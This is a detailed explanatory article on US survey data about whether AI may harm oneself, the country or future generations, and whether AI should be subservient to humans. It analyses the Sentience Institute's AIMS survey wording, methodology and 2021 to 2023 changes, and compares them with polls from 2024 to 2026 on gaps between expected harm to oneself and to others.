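# Public fear of AI harm to oneself, one's country and future generations, and whether people want AI to be subservient to humans

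## The four survey statements and how to read the answers

Survey researchers have asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade, mostly about its uses, its effect on jobs and who should regulate it. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, surveyed US adults at the end of 2021 and again in the spring of 2023 for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It asked each respondent whether AI may harm them, the people of their country or later generations, and whether AI ought to be subservient to humans.

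Respondents did not answer questions in the strict sense. They read statements and marked how far they agreed. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, give the wording:

- "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans" (code SI1)
- "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally" (code SI2)
- "Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA" (code SI3)
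- "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" (code SI4)

The researchers defined robots/AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans", such as robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems. These entities may or may not have bodies and "may exist now or in the future". Respondents saw this definition at the start and again on every page that used the term.

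The category is very wide by design, so one person may have had a robot vacuum cleaner in mind and another a machine from a film when they marked the same scale. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that they left product and company names out of the main survey so that its wording would still make sense years or decades later. The first respondents answered about a year before ChatGPT came out.

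### What "may be harmful" leaves out

Pauketat and colleagues adapted the harm statements from a 2017 article by Jagadish Thaker, Xiaoquan Zhao and Anthony Leiserowitz on media use and views of global warming in India. In *Global Warming Risk Perceptions in India*, Thaker, Smith and Leiserowitz (2020) analysed interviews from 2011 in which people rated how much global warming would harm them personally, their family, their community, people in India, future generations, and plants and animals. The answers ran from "not at all" to "a great deal". Other questions covered how soon the harm would start, and whether cyclones, famines, heat waves and epidemics would become more or less common over 20 years. In the United States, George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2017) used the same form of question, asking how much global warming would harm each of twelve possible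 victims, from "you personally" to future generations.

AIMS kept oneself, one's country and future generations as the possible victims of harm, and dropped nearly everything else. It changed "how much will it harm" to "may be harmful", so the scale records how strongly a person agrees rather than how much harm they expect. Someone can strongly agree that AI may do a little damage. The statements don't specify a kind of harm, a probability or a date, so losing a job to software, a car crash and the end of civilisation would all count.

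How much this matters is easy to see where a pollster did ask about degrees. Verasight, a polling firm, put the climate questions to 1,000 US adults in March 2026. According to Verasight's *Half of Americans expect personal harm from climate change* (2026), 17.8% expected a great deal of harm to themselves, 33.1% a moderate amount and 21.5% only a little. A headline writer could take 18%, 51% or 72% from that one question. All of the 72% ought to agree that climate change "may be harmful to me personally", and so might some of the 7% who did not know. The companion page, Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans say climate change will harm future generations* (2026), makes a further comparison possible:

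| Harm expected from climate change | To them personally | To future generations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 17.8% | 46.4% | 28.6 points |
| At least a moderate amount | 50.9% | 65.5% | 14.6 points |
| At least a little | 72.4% | 81.7% | 9.3 points |

The lower the threshold for harm, the closer the two groups of answers are. "May be harmful" is about the lowest possible threshold, so AIMS could understate how much more harm people expect for others than for themselves. The AIMS answers don't record degrees of harm, so they can't be used to make the same table for AI.

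The statements also differ in scope, so some difference between the answers would appear even among people who felt no safer than their neighbours. The respondents live in the United States, so anyone who thinks AI may harm them personally should accept that it may harm people in the USA, but someone can expect harm to people in the USA without expecting to be harmed. "Future generations" has no end date and covers everyone who will ever be born, while "me personally" covers one lifetime.

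### Possible harm, likely harm and felt fear

News stories tend to report results like these as "fear of AI". "Fear" can mean that a person thinks harm is possible, thinks it is likely, or is actually afraid. To agree with the AIMS statements, a person only has to think harm is possible. Similarly, a person can agree that a kitchen knife may harm them without expecting an injury or feeling afraid.

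A survey has to ask about likelihood directly to measure whether people think a harm is likely. In a supplementary wave of AIMS in mid-2023, Anthis and colleagues included the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction". About 48% agreed, compared with roughly 75% who agreed in that spring's main survey that AI may harm future generations. The drop does not measure the effect of the word "likely" alone, since extinction is also far worse than most harms and different people answered. But it is a reason not to read the 75% as the share of people who expect AI to harm future generations.

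Fear is an emotion, and psychologists measure it separately from perceived risk. Thaker and colleagues describe two ways people deal with danger: "risk as analysis", which is slow and deliberate, and "risk as feelings", which is quick and intuitive. In their Indian data, people who worried more about global warming also tended to expect more harm from it, but worry accounted for only 3% of the variation in perceived risk. They note that the link is stronger in studies from richer countries.

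American climate surveys also show that people's feelings about a threat can differ from their expectations of personal harm. In the Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2019), 53% said they felt helpless about global warming and 43% thought it would harm them personally, so some people must have felt helpless without expecting to be harmed. In YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, many respondents felt anxiety or grief about climate change, but only 16% expected it to do them a large amount of harm in the next 50 years.

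Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, using a database of about 1,800 survey questions, and found that the vast majority are about what people think rather than what they feel or do. The same is true of the AIMS harm statements, although Anthis and colleagues introduce them as a measure of how threatened participants "felt". The researchers call the average of the three answers "Perceived Threat", and "perceived" is the better word, because a high score means that a person readily agrees that harm could happen, whether or not they dread it. The supplementary wave included a question closer to feeling, borrowed from the pollster YouGov, on how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. That is not a clean measure of feeling either, since people can call themselves concerned about a public issue without much emotion.

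### Bryson's essay and the word "subservient"

The statement about subservience was inspired by an essay by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, not by climate research. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as servants, not as companions of equal standing. She specified that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own", not "people you own". She wrote that having servants is useful provided nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She considered it right for people to own robots, but wrong to let owners believe that their robots are persons.

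Bryson's reasons concern the effects on humans. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and she thought a robot companion would use up some of both. Organisations can also use machines to avoid responsibility. In one of her examples, a train skips its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The stakes are higher with weapons, because if the public accepts that a military robot can be to blame for a killing, the commanders who sent it escape blame. Bryson wanted makers and operators to remain responsible, as they are for any other tool.

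Bryson chose the title partly to attract attention. In "The Robot Uprising", an episode of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, she recalls choosing it on her third attempt to get the argument across, after the first two had failed.

Bryson argued that engineers should never make robots that can suffer, so she was not defending the enslavement of such beings. She thought robot builders have a duty to make machines to which their owners owe nothing, with mass-produced bodies, memories backed up elsewhere and no capacity for distress. If a human and a robot were in a burning building, nobody should then hesitate to save the human rather than the robot. Her later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, turns this into a general rule that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

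Not every philosopher thinks design can solve the problem. Some leading theories hold that consciousness comes from certain kinds of information processing, and Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that future AI systems could, for all anyone knows, have what those theories require. If so, their servitude would itself raise a moral question. That question applies to SI1 because the AIMS definition includes virtual copies of human brains. A respondent who agrees with SI1 has technically agreed that a digital copy of a person should be subservient, though probably few had that in mind.

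Bryson also did not argue that people must keep robots subservient because robots are dangerous. She and a co-author had earlier attributed both unreasonable fear of robots and deep moral concern for them to confusion about what makes someone human. So a person who agrees with SI1 because AI frightens them reaches a conclusion similar to Bryson's, but for a different reason. Another person may give the same answer because they see robots as appliances, and appliances do what people tell them to do.

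The answers are also hard to interpret because the researchers did not define "subservient". It can mean that AI should obey instructions, that it should rank below humans, or that humans should always be able to switch it off. These meanings can conflict. For example, an AI system that refuses to help its user commit a crime but never resists shutdown is disobedient but fully under control. The statement also doesn't specify whether the owner, the user, the manufacturer or a government should be in charge.

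Two other statements in the same questionnaire are less ambiguous. One is that artificial beings always count for less than humans morally, and the other is that humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want. Pauketat and colleagues treated these as a measure of prejudice against artificial beings and kept SI1 separate, which is sensible because a person can want machines to follow orders without holding either view.

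### From answers to percentages

For each statement, respondents could choose "strongly agree", "agree", "somewhat agree", "somewhat disagree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree", with "no opinion" as a separate choice at the end. The scale has no neutral midpoint, so someone who leans neither way has to pick a side or choose "no opinion".

The researchers' published percentages, called agreement shares from here on, add up the three levels of agreement and leave out everyone with no opinion. Both choices raise the figure. "Somewhat agree" counts as much as "strongly agree", although of four people who predicted the 2021 results, only two counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. In 2021, an average of about 11% had no opinion on the harm statements, and about 14% had none on subservience. If 60% of those with an opinion agree and 11% of respondents have none, about 53% of all respondents agree,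 so an agreement share just over half can mean that less than half of all respondents agreed.

The perceived threat index handles "no opinion" answers differently. To compute it, Pauketat and colleagues turned the answers into numbers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree", with "no opinion" as 4, and averaged the three harm statements. Someone who agrees about future generations (6), somewhat agrees about people in the USA (5) and has no opinion about themselves (4) scores 5. This method keeps everyone in the analysis, but it treats having no opinion as being halfway between agreeing and disagreeing.

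All four statements are also worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read (acquiescence) will raise every figure. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Acquiescence distorts the level of agreement with any one statement more than it distorts comparisons among the harm statements, which are almost identical in form and should be affected about equally.

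The 1,232 respondents in 2021 came from opt-in panels, which can only reach people who have signed up to take surveys. Random sampling, by contrast, gives nearly everybody a known chance of taking part. For the 2011 Indian survey, researchers randomly selected constituencies, then polling stations, then names from the electoral roll, and sent interviewers to those people's homes. Even so, only about 40% of the people they contacted completed the interview.

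The AIMS researchers set quotas to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, then gave some respondents more weight than others to correct the remaining mismatch. People with postgraduate degrees made up 16% of the 2021 sample but 13% of the population, so on education alone each would count as about 0.8 of a person. The weighting procedure, called raking, adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats until the sample matches the census on all of them. It cannot correct for characteristics nobody measured. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, the weighted figures will still be inaccurate.

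Weighting also reduces precision. Pauketat and colleagues report that their 1,232 weighted answers carry about as much information as 942 unweighted ones. For a result near 50%, the usual formula then gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 942), or about 3.2 percentage points either way. For a change between two surveys of this size, the margin is about 4.5 points. The formula assumes a random sample, so for a panel these margins are minimums. They include chance variation in sampling but not possible bias in who signed up.

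AIMS is a repeated cross-section, although Anthis and colleagues call it longitudinal, a word that often means following the same individuals over time. In 2023, the researchers put the same statements to new people and excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier wave. If agreement rose, opinion in the population probably changed, but the data cannot show whether a few people changed their minds completely or many moved one step on the scale.

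## What Americans answered in 2021 and 2023

At the end of 2021, Americans who had an opinion split almost evenly on whether AI may harm them personally. Clear majorities agreed that it may harm people in the USA and future generations, and four in five agreed that it should be subservient to humans. By the spring of 2023, agreement with all three harm statements had risen. Pauketat and colleagues published the 2021 figures for harm to others and for subservience, and Anthis and colleagues compared the two years:

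| Robots/AIs... | Nov–Dec 2021 | Apr–May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| may be harmful to me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% | +8.0 points |
| may be harmful to people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% | +5.9 points |
| may be harmful to future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 points |
| should be subservient to humans | 80.1% | – | – |

The last row has only the 2021 share, 80%, which was measured before ChatGPT's release. Pauketat and colleagues chart the 2023 answers on subservience in that year's report, but they don't state the percentage in the text or list subservience among the answers that changed significantly. The raw answers from both years are in their public dataset.

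### The two samples

Pauketat and colleagues preregistered the survey in October 2021, filing their hypotheses, predictions and planned analyses on a public site before collecting any answers. They amended the plan in December, while answers were still coming in. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) explains that people in some income and education categories had proved hard to recruit, so the team raised its recruitment target.

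The 2023 survey was smaller than the 2021 survey but more precise. After weighting, its 1,169 answers had an effective sample size of 1,109, compared with 942 in 2021, which suggests that recruitment went better in 2023.

In both years the four statements were part of a questionnaire that had 86 questions, by the Sentience Institute's count. Most of it concerned sentient AIs, meaning AIs that can have good and bad experiences. It opened with two blocks in random order, one on how people should treat AIs and one on relations between AIs and humans. The harm and subservience statements were in the block on relations, so roughly half the respondents had considered whether it is wrong to torture a sentient AI before they were asked whether AI might hurt them. A short poll about chatbots and self-driving cars might well have produced different percentages.

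However, that context can't easily explain the rise, because the questionnaire was the same both times except for a small change to how people typed "never" or "already" when guessing how soon AIs would become sentient.

The 2023 respondents were not the same people as in 2021, so the 8-point rise in expected personal harm could mean that 8 in 100 people moved from disagreeing to agreeing, or that 20 moved towards agreeing and 12 moved away.

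### Counting the people with no opinion

The agreement shares exclude everyone who chose "no opinion", and the 2021 majority on personal harm was not a majority of all respondents. An average of 10.78% had no opinion on the three harm statements that year. Pauketat gives a separate figure of 9.50% for the statement about future generations, so the other two must have averaged about 11.4%, or (3 × 10.78 − 9.50) ÷ 2. Multiplying each agreement share by the proportion who had an opinion gives the share of all respondents who agreed, which for personal harm is 50.7% × 0.886, or about 45%.

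| Statement in 2021 | Agreed, of those with an opinion | No opinion | Agreed, of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to me personally | 50.7% | about 11.4% | about 45% |
| Harm to people in the USA | 64.5% | about 11.4% | about 57% |
| Harm to future generations | 69.2% | 9.5% | about 63% |
| Should be subservient | 80.1% | 14.2% | about 69% |

In 2021, about 45% of all respondents agreed that AI might harm them personally, 44% disagreed and 11% had no opinion, so those who agreed were not a majority. In 2023 they probably were, but only just. If the proportion with no opinion stayed at 11%, the 58.7% agreement among people with an opinion corresponds to about 52% of all respondents. More than two-thirds of all respondents agreed that AI should be subservient to humans, even if everyone with no opinion is counted as disagreeing.

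Some of the rise could have come from people with no opinion making up their minds. Many more Americans had heard of AI by 2023, and if most of the newly decided agreed, the share agreeing would go up even if nobody else changed their view. But even if all 11% with no opinion had come to agree by 2023 that AI may harm them, the share would have been about 56%, below the 58.7% that the researchers found. The same calculation gives 68.5% for people in the USA and 72% for future generations, below the actual 70.4% and 74.7%. So at least some of the rise seems to come from a fall in the number of people who disagreed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the gaps are two or three points, which is within sampling error.

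### How firm the rise is

A standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from questioning a random sample instead of everybody. The standard error of a change combines the errors of both surveys. For personal harm, using the effective sample sizes, it is:

√(0.507 × 0.493 ÷ 942 + 0.587 × 0.413 ÷ 1,109) ≈ 0.022

That is 2.2 percentage points, or about 2.3 after excluding people with no opinion. The 8-point rise is more than three times as large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. The same calculation gives intervals of about 2 to 10 points for the rise for people in the USA and 1.6 to 9.4 points for future generations. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that agreement rose than of how much it rose. These calculations treat the panels as random samples, which makes the results look more reliable than they are.

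Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 questions and indices across the two years. At the usual 5% threshold, about five differences would look significant by chance even if public opinion had not changed. The researchers therefore corrected for the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among significant results. Nine changes remained significant after the correction, including the rise in the perceived threat index. Respondents in 2023 also thought current AIs were better at thinking analytically, reported more exposure to news and stories about AI, and gave higher odds that sentient AI will exist within 100 years.

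In its most common form, this strict correction requires the ninth-smallest of 93 p-values to be below 9 ÷ 93 × 0.05, or about 0.005. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed.) By the simple calculation above, the rise in personal harm has a p-value of roughly 0.0003, which passes easily. The other two rises have p-values of about 0.004 and 0.006, close to the threshold. The evidence for a general increase in perceived threat is therefore stronger than the evidence for an increase for either group of other people taken separately.

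Respondents in 2023 were more likely to agree with the harm statements, but this is unlikely to be because they were readier to agree with statements in general. That would also have been expected to raise agreement on the survey's other agree-disagree questions. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect instead fell from 74.9% in 2021 to about 71%, and support for giving them legal rights hardly changed, from 37% to 38%. Pauketat and colleagues describe opinion in 2023 as largely consistent with 2021, so the rise in perceived threat stands out.

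The share of Americans expecting AI to harm future generations exceeded the share expecting it to harm themselves by 18.5 percentage points in 2021 and 16.0 in 2023. This 2.5-point narrowing could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that AI had started to feel like a more personal threat. Its standard error is about 1.7 points even under the assumption that makes it smallest, which is that everyone who expected harm to themselves also expected it for future generations.

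### What forecasters expected

Before the survey, Sentience Institute researchers predicted the results for 77 items, giving each a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 62 ranges would have done so if the researchers had judged their uncertainty well. According to Pauketat, 53 did, and 18 of the 24 misses were underestimates.

The institute also put five of the questions to users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events and unpublished results. They made their predictions in the first half of March 2022, when the answers were already in but the data were not yet public:

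| Question in the 2021 survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be harmful to future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Support a global ban on developing AI sentience | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AIs | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| AI welfare is among the world's most important social issues | 3.7% | 30.3% |
| AI sentience could ever be possible ("yes") | 38.6% | 34.8% |

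As a group, the 31 people who forecast the harm question came within four points of the result, though the middle half of their predictions ran from 53% to 78%, so they weren't especially sure. They may have had more to go on than they did for robots' legal rights, since ordinary polls had asked about fear of robots for years but had almost never asked about legal rights.

Among their larger errors, the forecasters guessed too low on all four agree-disagree statements and too high on the only yes-no question. They may have misjudged the public's sympathy for AIs, or respondents may have tended to agree with statements whatever they said, a bias called acquiescence. It is hard to believe that three in ten Americans with an opinion really ranked the welfare of robots among the world's most important social issues in 2021.

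Pauketat and colleagues considered whether respondents were just trying to sound kind. High agreement with less kind statements, including those on threat and subservience, reassured them. This reasonably addresses the worry about kindness, but it doesn't rule out acquiescence, because a person who agrees with every statement will agree both that AI deserves respect and that it is dangerous.

The spread of the answers provides better evidence. Agreement ranged from 30% on the importance of AI welfare to 82% on protecting sentient AIs from people who enjoy hurting them. At most about 30% of respondents with an opinion could therefore have agreed with every statement, and the true proportion is probably far smaller. If it was one in ten, excluding them would lower agreement on personal harm in 2021 from 50.7% to about 45%, and agreement on subservience from 80% to 78%. The even split on personal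 harm therefore depends partly on these respondents, but the majority for subservience doesn't.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the rise

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after the first survey and five months before the second. Other changes in the answers fit the idea that ChatGPT made people more wary. Respondents in 2023 rated AI's analytical ability higher, as one would expect after millions had watched a program write essays, and reported more exposure to news and stories about AI. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that rapid progress in AI and heavier press coverage of its dangers may both have contributed to the increased wariness.

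Two surveys can't show whether the release caused the increase. Nobody knows what the trend was before November 2021, so perceived threat may already have been rising. Without a survey in the autumn of 2022, it is also impossible to tell whether the increase came before or after the release. There is no comparison group either, since everyone in the United States lived through the same 17 months.

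"ChatGPT" as an explanation could also cover several causes. Some people used it and found it unnerving, and many more only read or heard about it. Others may have been reacting to warnings from AI researchers, which were not about ChatGPT itself but which newspapers might have printed less prominently without it. Surveying the same people before and after ChatGPT's release, and recording who had used it, could have begun to separate these causes.

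*What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024), by Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University, also found a shift in American attitudes between 2021 and 2023, using random samples. Because a second team found a shift with a different sampling method, the AIMS result is less likely to be a quirk of one set of panels. But the team's two surveys were also conducted before and after the same release, so they don't settle what caused the shift either.

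### The later waves

The institute ran a third wave in November and December 2024 with 1,099 adults, recruited as usual through the polling company Ipsos. It also gave the questionnaire to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website many academics use to recruit paid participants, using the site's "Representative Sample" option. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) focuses on the differences between the two groups.

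The Ipsos respondents averaged 4.72 on the perceived threat index before weighting, where 4 is the midpoint and 5 means "somewhat agree". The Prolific respondents averaged 4.47. Of the Prolific respondents, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos respondents. The measured differences between the two groups, such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI, did not explain the gap in perceived threat. Based on all these differences, the Prolific group should have felt slightly more threatened than the Ipsos group.

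In 2024, 66% of the Ipsos sample and 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, though both samples were labelled "representative". The choice of recruitment source therefore made a nine-point difference, as large as the change in expected personal harm between 2021 and 2023. AIMS recruited through Ipsos each time, so its comparisons between years are more trustworthy than the level in any single year. However, Ipsos drew people from several companies' panels, including its own iSay as well as Dynata and Disqo, and a different mix from one wave to the next could have moved the answers a little.

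Support for a ban on sentient AI came closest to showing a trend across all three waves, rising from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Wariness of this kind of AI had evidently not faded two years after ChatGPT appeared, although a person could support the ban out of concern for the AI. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the institute collected another main wave and a supplement in 2025, but gives no results.

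## Polls on harm to oneself, one's country and humanity in 2025 and 2026

In the AIMS survey, more Americans expected AI to harm people in the USA than to harm them personally, and even more expected it to harm future generations. Other pollsters asked about similar harms in 2025 and 2026, with their own wording. When they asked about the respondent and about other people in the same form, the share who expected harm to themselves was 8 to 25 percentage points lower. There is much less evidence on future generations, because these pollsters asked about today's young people or the survival of humanity instead.

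Most of these polls also asked people to weigh harm against good. Someone who expects AI to do them a little harm and a lot of good would agree with the AIMS statement that AI "may be harmful to me personally", but would tell these pollsters it will do more good than harm. This is one reason many of the percentages below are lower than the AIMS ones, so the difference doesn't mean Americans have become less worried since 2023.

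### Harm to oneself

In August 2024, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,410 US adults whether the increased use of AI was more likely to harm or benefit them personally. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43% chose harm, 24% chose benefit and 33% were not sure. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so this result doesn't depend on who signs up for online surveys. Leaving out the people who were unsure, as AIMS does with "no opinion", would raise the share who chose harm from 43% to 64%.

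Quinnipiac University in Connecticut has asked a similar question three times. Live interviewers call random telephone numbers and ask whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in "your day-to-day life". *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on interviews with 1,562 adults from 3 to 7 April 2025, found that 44% expected more harm and 38% more good. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews with 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026, found that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. A third poll, released on 30 September 2026 and also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found 53% and 34%.

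The increase from 44% to 55% is too large to attribute to chance, since the margin of error for a change between the two polls is 4 to 5 points. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good fell by 4 points, so much of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion. The later drop from 55% to 53% is well within the margin of error.

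Several pollsters also asked workers about their own jobs, and the answers depended heavily on what counted as harm. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a figure of 41% from a survey that ended the same week, but its question covered shorter hours as well as job loss. A higher figure would be expected because shorter hours are less severe and more common than a job becoming obsolete.

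The period a question asks about also matters. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens from 14 to 16 August 2025, found that 22% of employed people were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job. Among everyone who had not retired, 35% were worried about its impact on their future career. AIMS gave no date, so its respondents could have been thinking of the present or the future.

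### Harm to the country and to society

Pew's August 2024 survey also asked what impact AI would have on the U.S. over the next 20 years. It found that 35% expected a negative impact, 17% a positive one and 33% an equal mixture, while 16% were not sure. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, Annenberg, a policy research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adult citizens about the next 10 years. In that survey, 42% expected a negative impact on the U.S., 17% a positive one and 32% an equal mixture.

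From 17 to 23 February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact on "society" over the next 20 years. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 40% expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mixture. These figures are within two points of Annenberg's, so the time span (10 or 20 years) and the wording ("the United States" or "society") seem to matter little. The share expecting a negative impact in Pew's polls was 35% in 2024, but Pew changed the question before 2026, so the five-point difference may not reflect only a change in opinion.

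Other pollsters asked about the effects AI has already had. In YouGov's mid-August survey, 44% said AI had had a negative impact on American society and 24% said a positive one. The news agency Reuters and the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were unsure or did not answer.

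In all five of these polls, between 35% and 44% gave a negative answer, although the polls differed in date, time horizon and wording. The share giving a positive answer varied much more, from 11% to 24% in these five polls, and reached 32% in another YouGov survey, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked 1,122 adult citizens from 8 to 11 August what the effects of AI on society "will be". The wording of the middle answer may be one reason. YouGov offered "neither positive nor negative", which 16% chose, while Pew and Annenberg offered "equally positive and negative", which about twice that share chose. Someone who expects plenty of good and some harm might choose Pew's middle answer but "somewhat positive" on YouGov's scale.

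None of the five polls found a majority expecting AI to be bad for the country on balance. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 70% of people with an opinion agreed that AI "may be harmful to people in the USA". Many Americans evidently think AI could harm people in their country but are not convinced that the harm will outweigh the good.

### Polls that asked about both

To test whether people expect less harm to themselves than to others, a pollster has to ask the same respondents about both and offer the same answer choices. Four surveys in 2025 and 2026 did this.

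- **University of Chicago and AP-NORC.** The university's Energy Policy Institute (EPIC) and the polling centre AP-NORC asked whether AI would do more to help or hurt over the next decade. They surveyed 3,154 adults from 2 to 18 September 2025, according to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025). EPIC reports that about two in five thought AI would do more to hurt society. It gives the answers on personal harm only by party, at 30% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans.
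- **University of Wisconsin–Madison.** Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults online from 7 to 16 October 2025 how risky AI would be for society, for "the average American" and for "you personally". They repeated the questions for generative AI, which creates text, images or music.
- **Pew.** Its February 2026 survey asked about AI's impact on respondents personally as well as on society.
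- **Fox News.** Balara (2026) reports a poll of voters, published on 23 April 2026, which asked whether AI helps or hurts "people's daily lives" and voters' own personal lives, among other things.

The table shows each survey's self-other gap, which is the share of respondents expecting harm to others minus the share expecting harm to themselves. The last row comes from Pew's 2024 survey, in which the two questions had different answer options.

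| Survey | Answer counted | Self | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, Sept 2025 | More hurt than help | 23–30% | about 40% (society) | about 10–17 points |
| Eom and colleagues, Oct 2025 | AI mostly or very risky | 24.1% | 34.7% (average American) | 10.6 points |
| | | 24.1% | 48.6% (society) | 24.5 points |
| Eom and colleagues, Oct 2025 | Generative AI very or extremely risky | 23.1% | 32.0% (average American) | 8.9 points |
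| | | 23.1% | 40.3% (society) | 17.2 points |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb 2026 | Negative impact over 20 years | 31% | 40% (society) | 9 points |
| Balara, Apr 2026 | AI hurts | 30% | 38% (people's daily lives) | 8 points |
| McClain and colleagues, Aug 2024 | Harm to self; negative impact on the U.S. | 43% | 35% (the U.S.) | −8 points |

EPIC's range is based on the assumption that the overall figure for personal harm lies between the two parties' figures. The gap in Pew's 2026 survey is far too large to be chance in a sample of 5,119. It appears in every age group, at 11 points among adults under 30 and 9 points among both those aged 30 to 49 and those 50 or over. Because Pew samples at random, the gap can't be a quirk of the opt-in panels that AIMS used.

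The Wisconsin survey is the most informative because it measures perceived risk to the average American separately from risk to society. Society includes elections, the economy and 340 million people, so AI could easily be risky for society without being risky for most individuals. The average American is a closer comparison for the respondent, since both are individuals. The gap between self and society was 24.5 points, of which 13.9 lay between society and the average American and only 10.6 between the average American and the respondent. The Pew and EPIC surveys also compare the respondent with society, so their gaps may similarly exaggerate how much safer people feel than a typical person.

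In Eom and colleagues' Wisconsin survey, the gap between self and society grew as the threshold for risk fell. It was 9.7 points when only the highest level of risk counted, 24.5 points when the top two levels counted and 27.1 points when "somewhat risky" also counted. The gap between self and the average American also grew, from 3.5 to 10.6 to 18.4 points. In Verasight's climate poll, the gap shrank as the threshold for harm fell, so the low threshold in AIMS's wording, "may be harmful", could hide part of the gap for AI. The Wisconsin results don't support that idea, though the survey asked about riskiness, which is not quite the same as harm, and didn't ask about future generations.

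### Where the gap disappears or reverses

In Pew's 2024 survey, more people expected AI to harm them than expected it to be bad for the U.S., the reverse of the order in AIMS. This is probably because the two Pew questions had different answer options. A third of respondents chose "equally positive and negative" for the U.S., but the question about personal harm had no such option, so people with mixed expectations had to choose harm, benefit or "not sure".

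Counting only people who picked a side makes the two questions more comparable. Of those, 64% expected harm to themselves (43 ÷ 67) and 67% expected a negative impact on the country (35 ÷ 52). The reversal disappears, but the gap in the usual direction is only three points. In 2026, when Pew offered the same answers to both questions, the usual order was clear. Among people who picked a side, 57% expected a negative impact on themselves and 71% on society.

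The same calculation removes the gap in the Fox News poll. Voters were less likely to think that AI hurts their own lives than that it hurts people's daily lives (30% against 38%), but they were also less likely to think that it helps (26% against 33%). Of those who picked a side, 54% chose "hurts" in both cases. These voters seem to have thought that AI affects them less than it affects other people, whether it helps or hurts.

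The other surveys found a different pattern for benefits. In Pew's 2026 survey, more people expected a positive impact on themselves (23%) than on society (16%). In the Wisconsin survey, 25.3% thought AI would be highly beneficial for themselves, compared with 22.7% for the average American and 25.5% for society. An earlier Fox News poll is closer to Pew's survey than to the later Fox poll. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that 50% of voters considered AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% considered it good for society in general. The finding that people expect less harm to themselves is therefore fairly robust, but it is less clear whether they also expect fewer benefits.

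Pew's 2024 project separately surveyed 1,013 people who work on AI or research it. Of these experts, 15% expected AI to harm them and 15% expected it to have a negative impact on the country. The two questions had different answer options, which differed in the same way as in the public survey, so the matching figures are weak evidence that experts see the two risks as equal.

The widest difference is on jobs, but it doesn't belong in the table because the two questions aren't directly comparable. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of adults thought that AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, while 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete. The 70% includes people who don't work, but that doesn't explain the difference, because 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer jobs. However, the first question was about what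 people thought would probably happen, and the second was about how concerned they were. A worker could also be right to expect fewer jobs overall and still expect to keep their own.

### Young people, future generations and humanity

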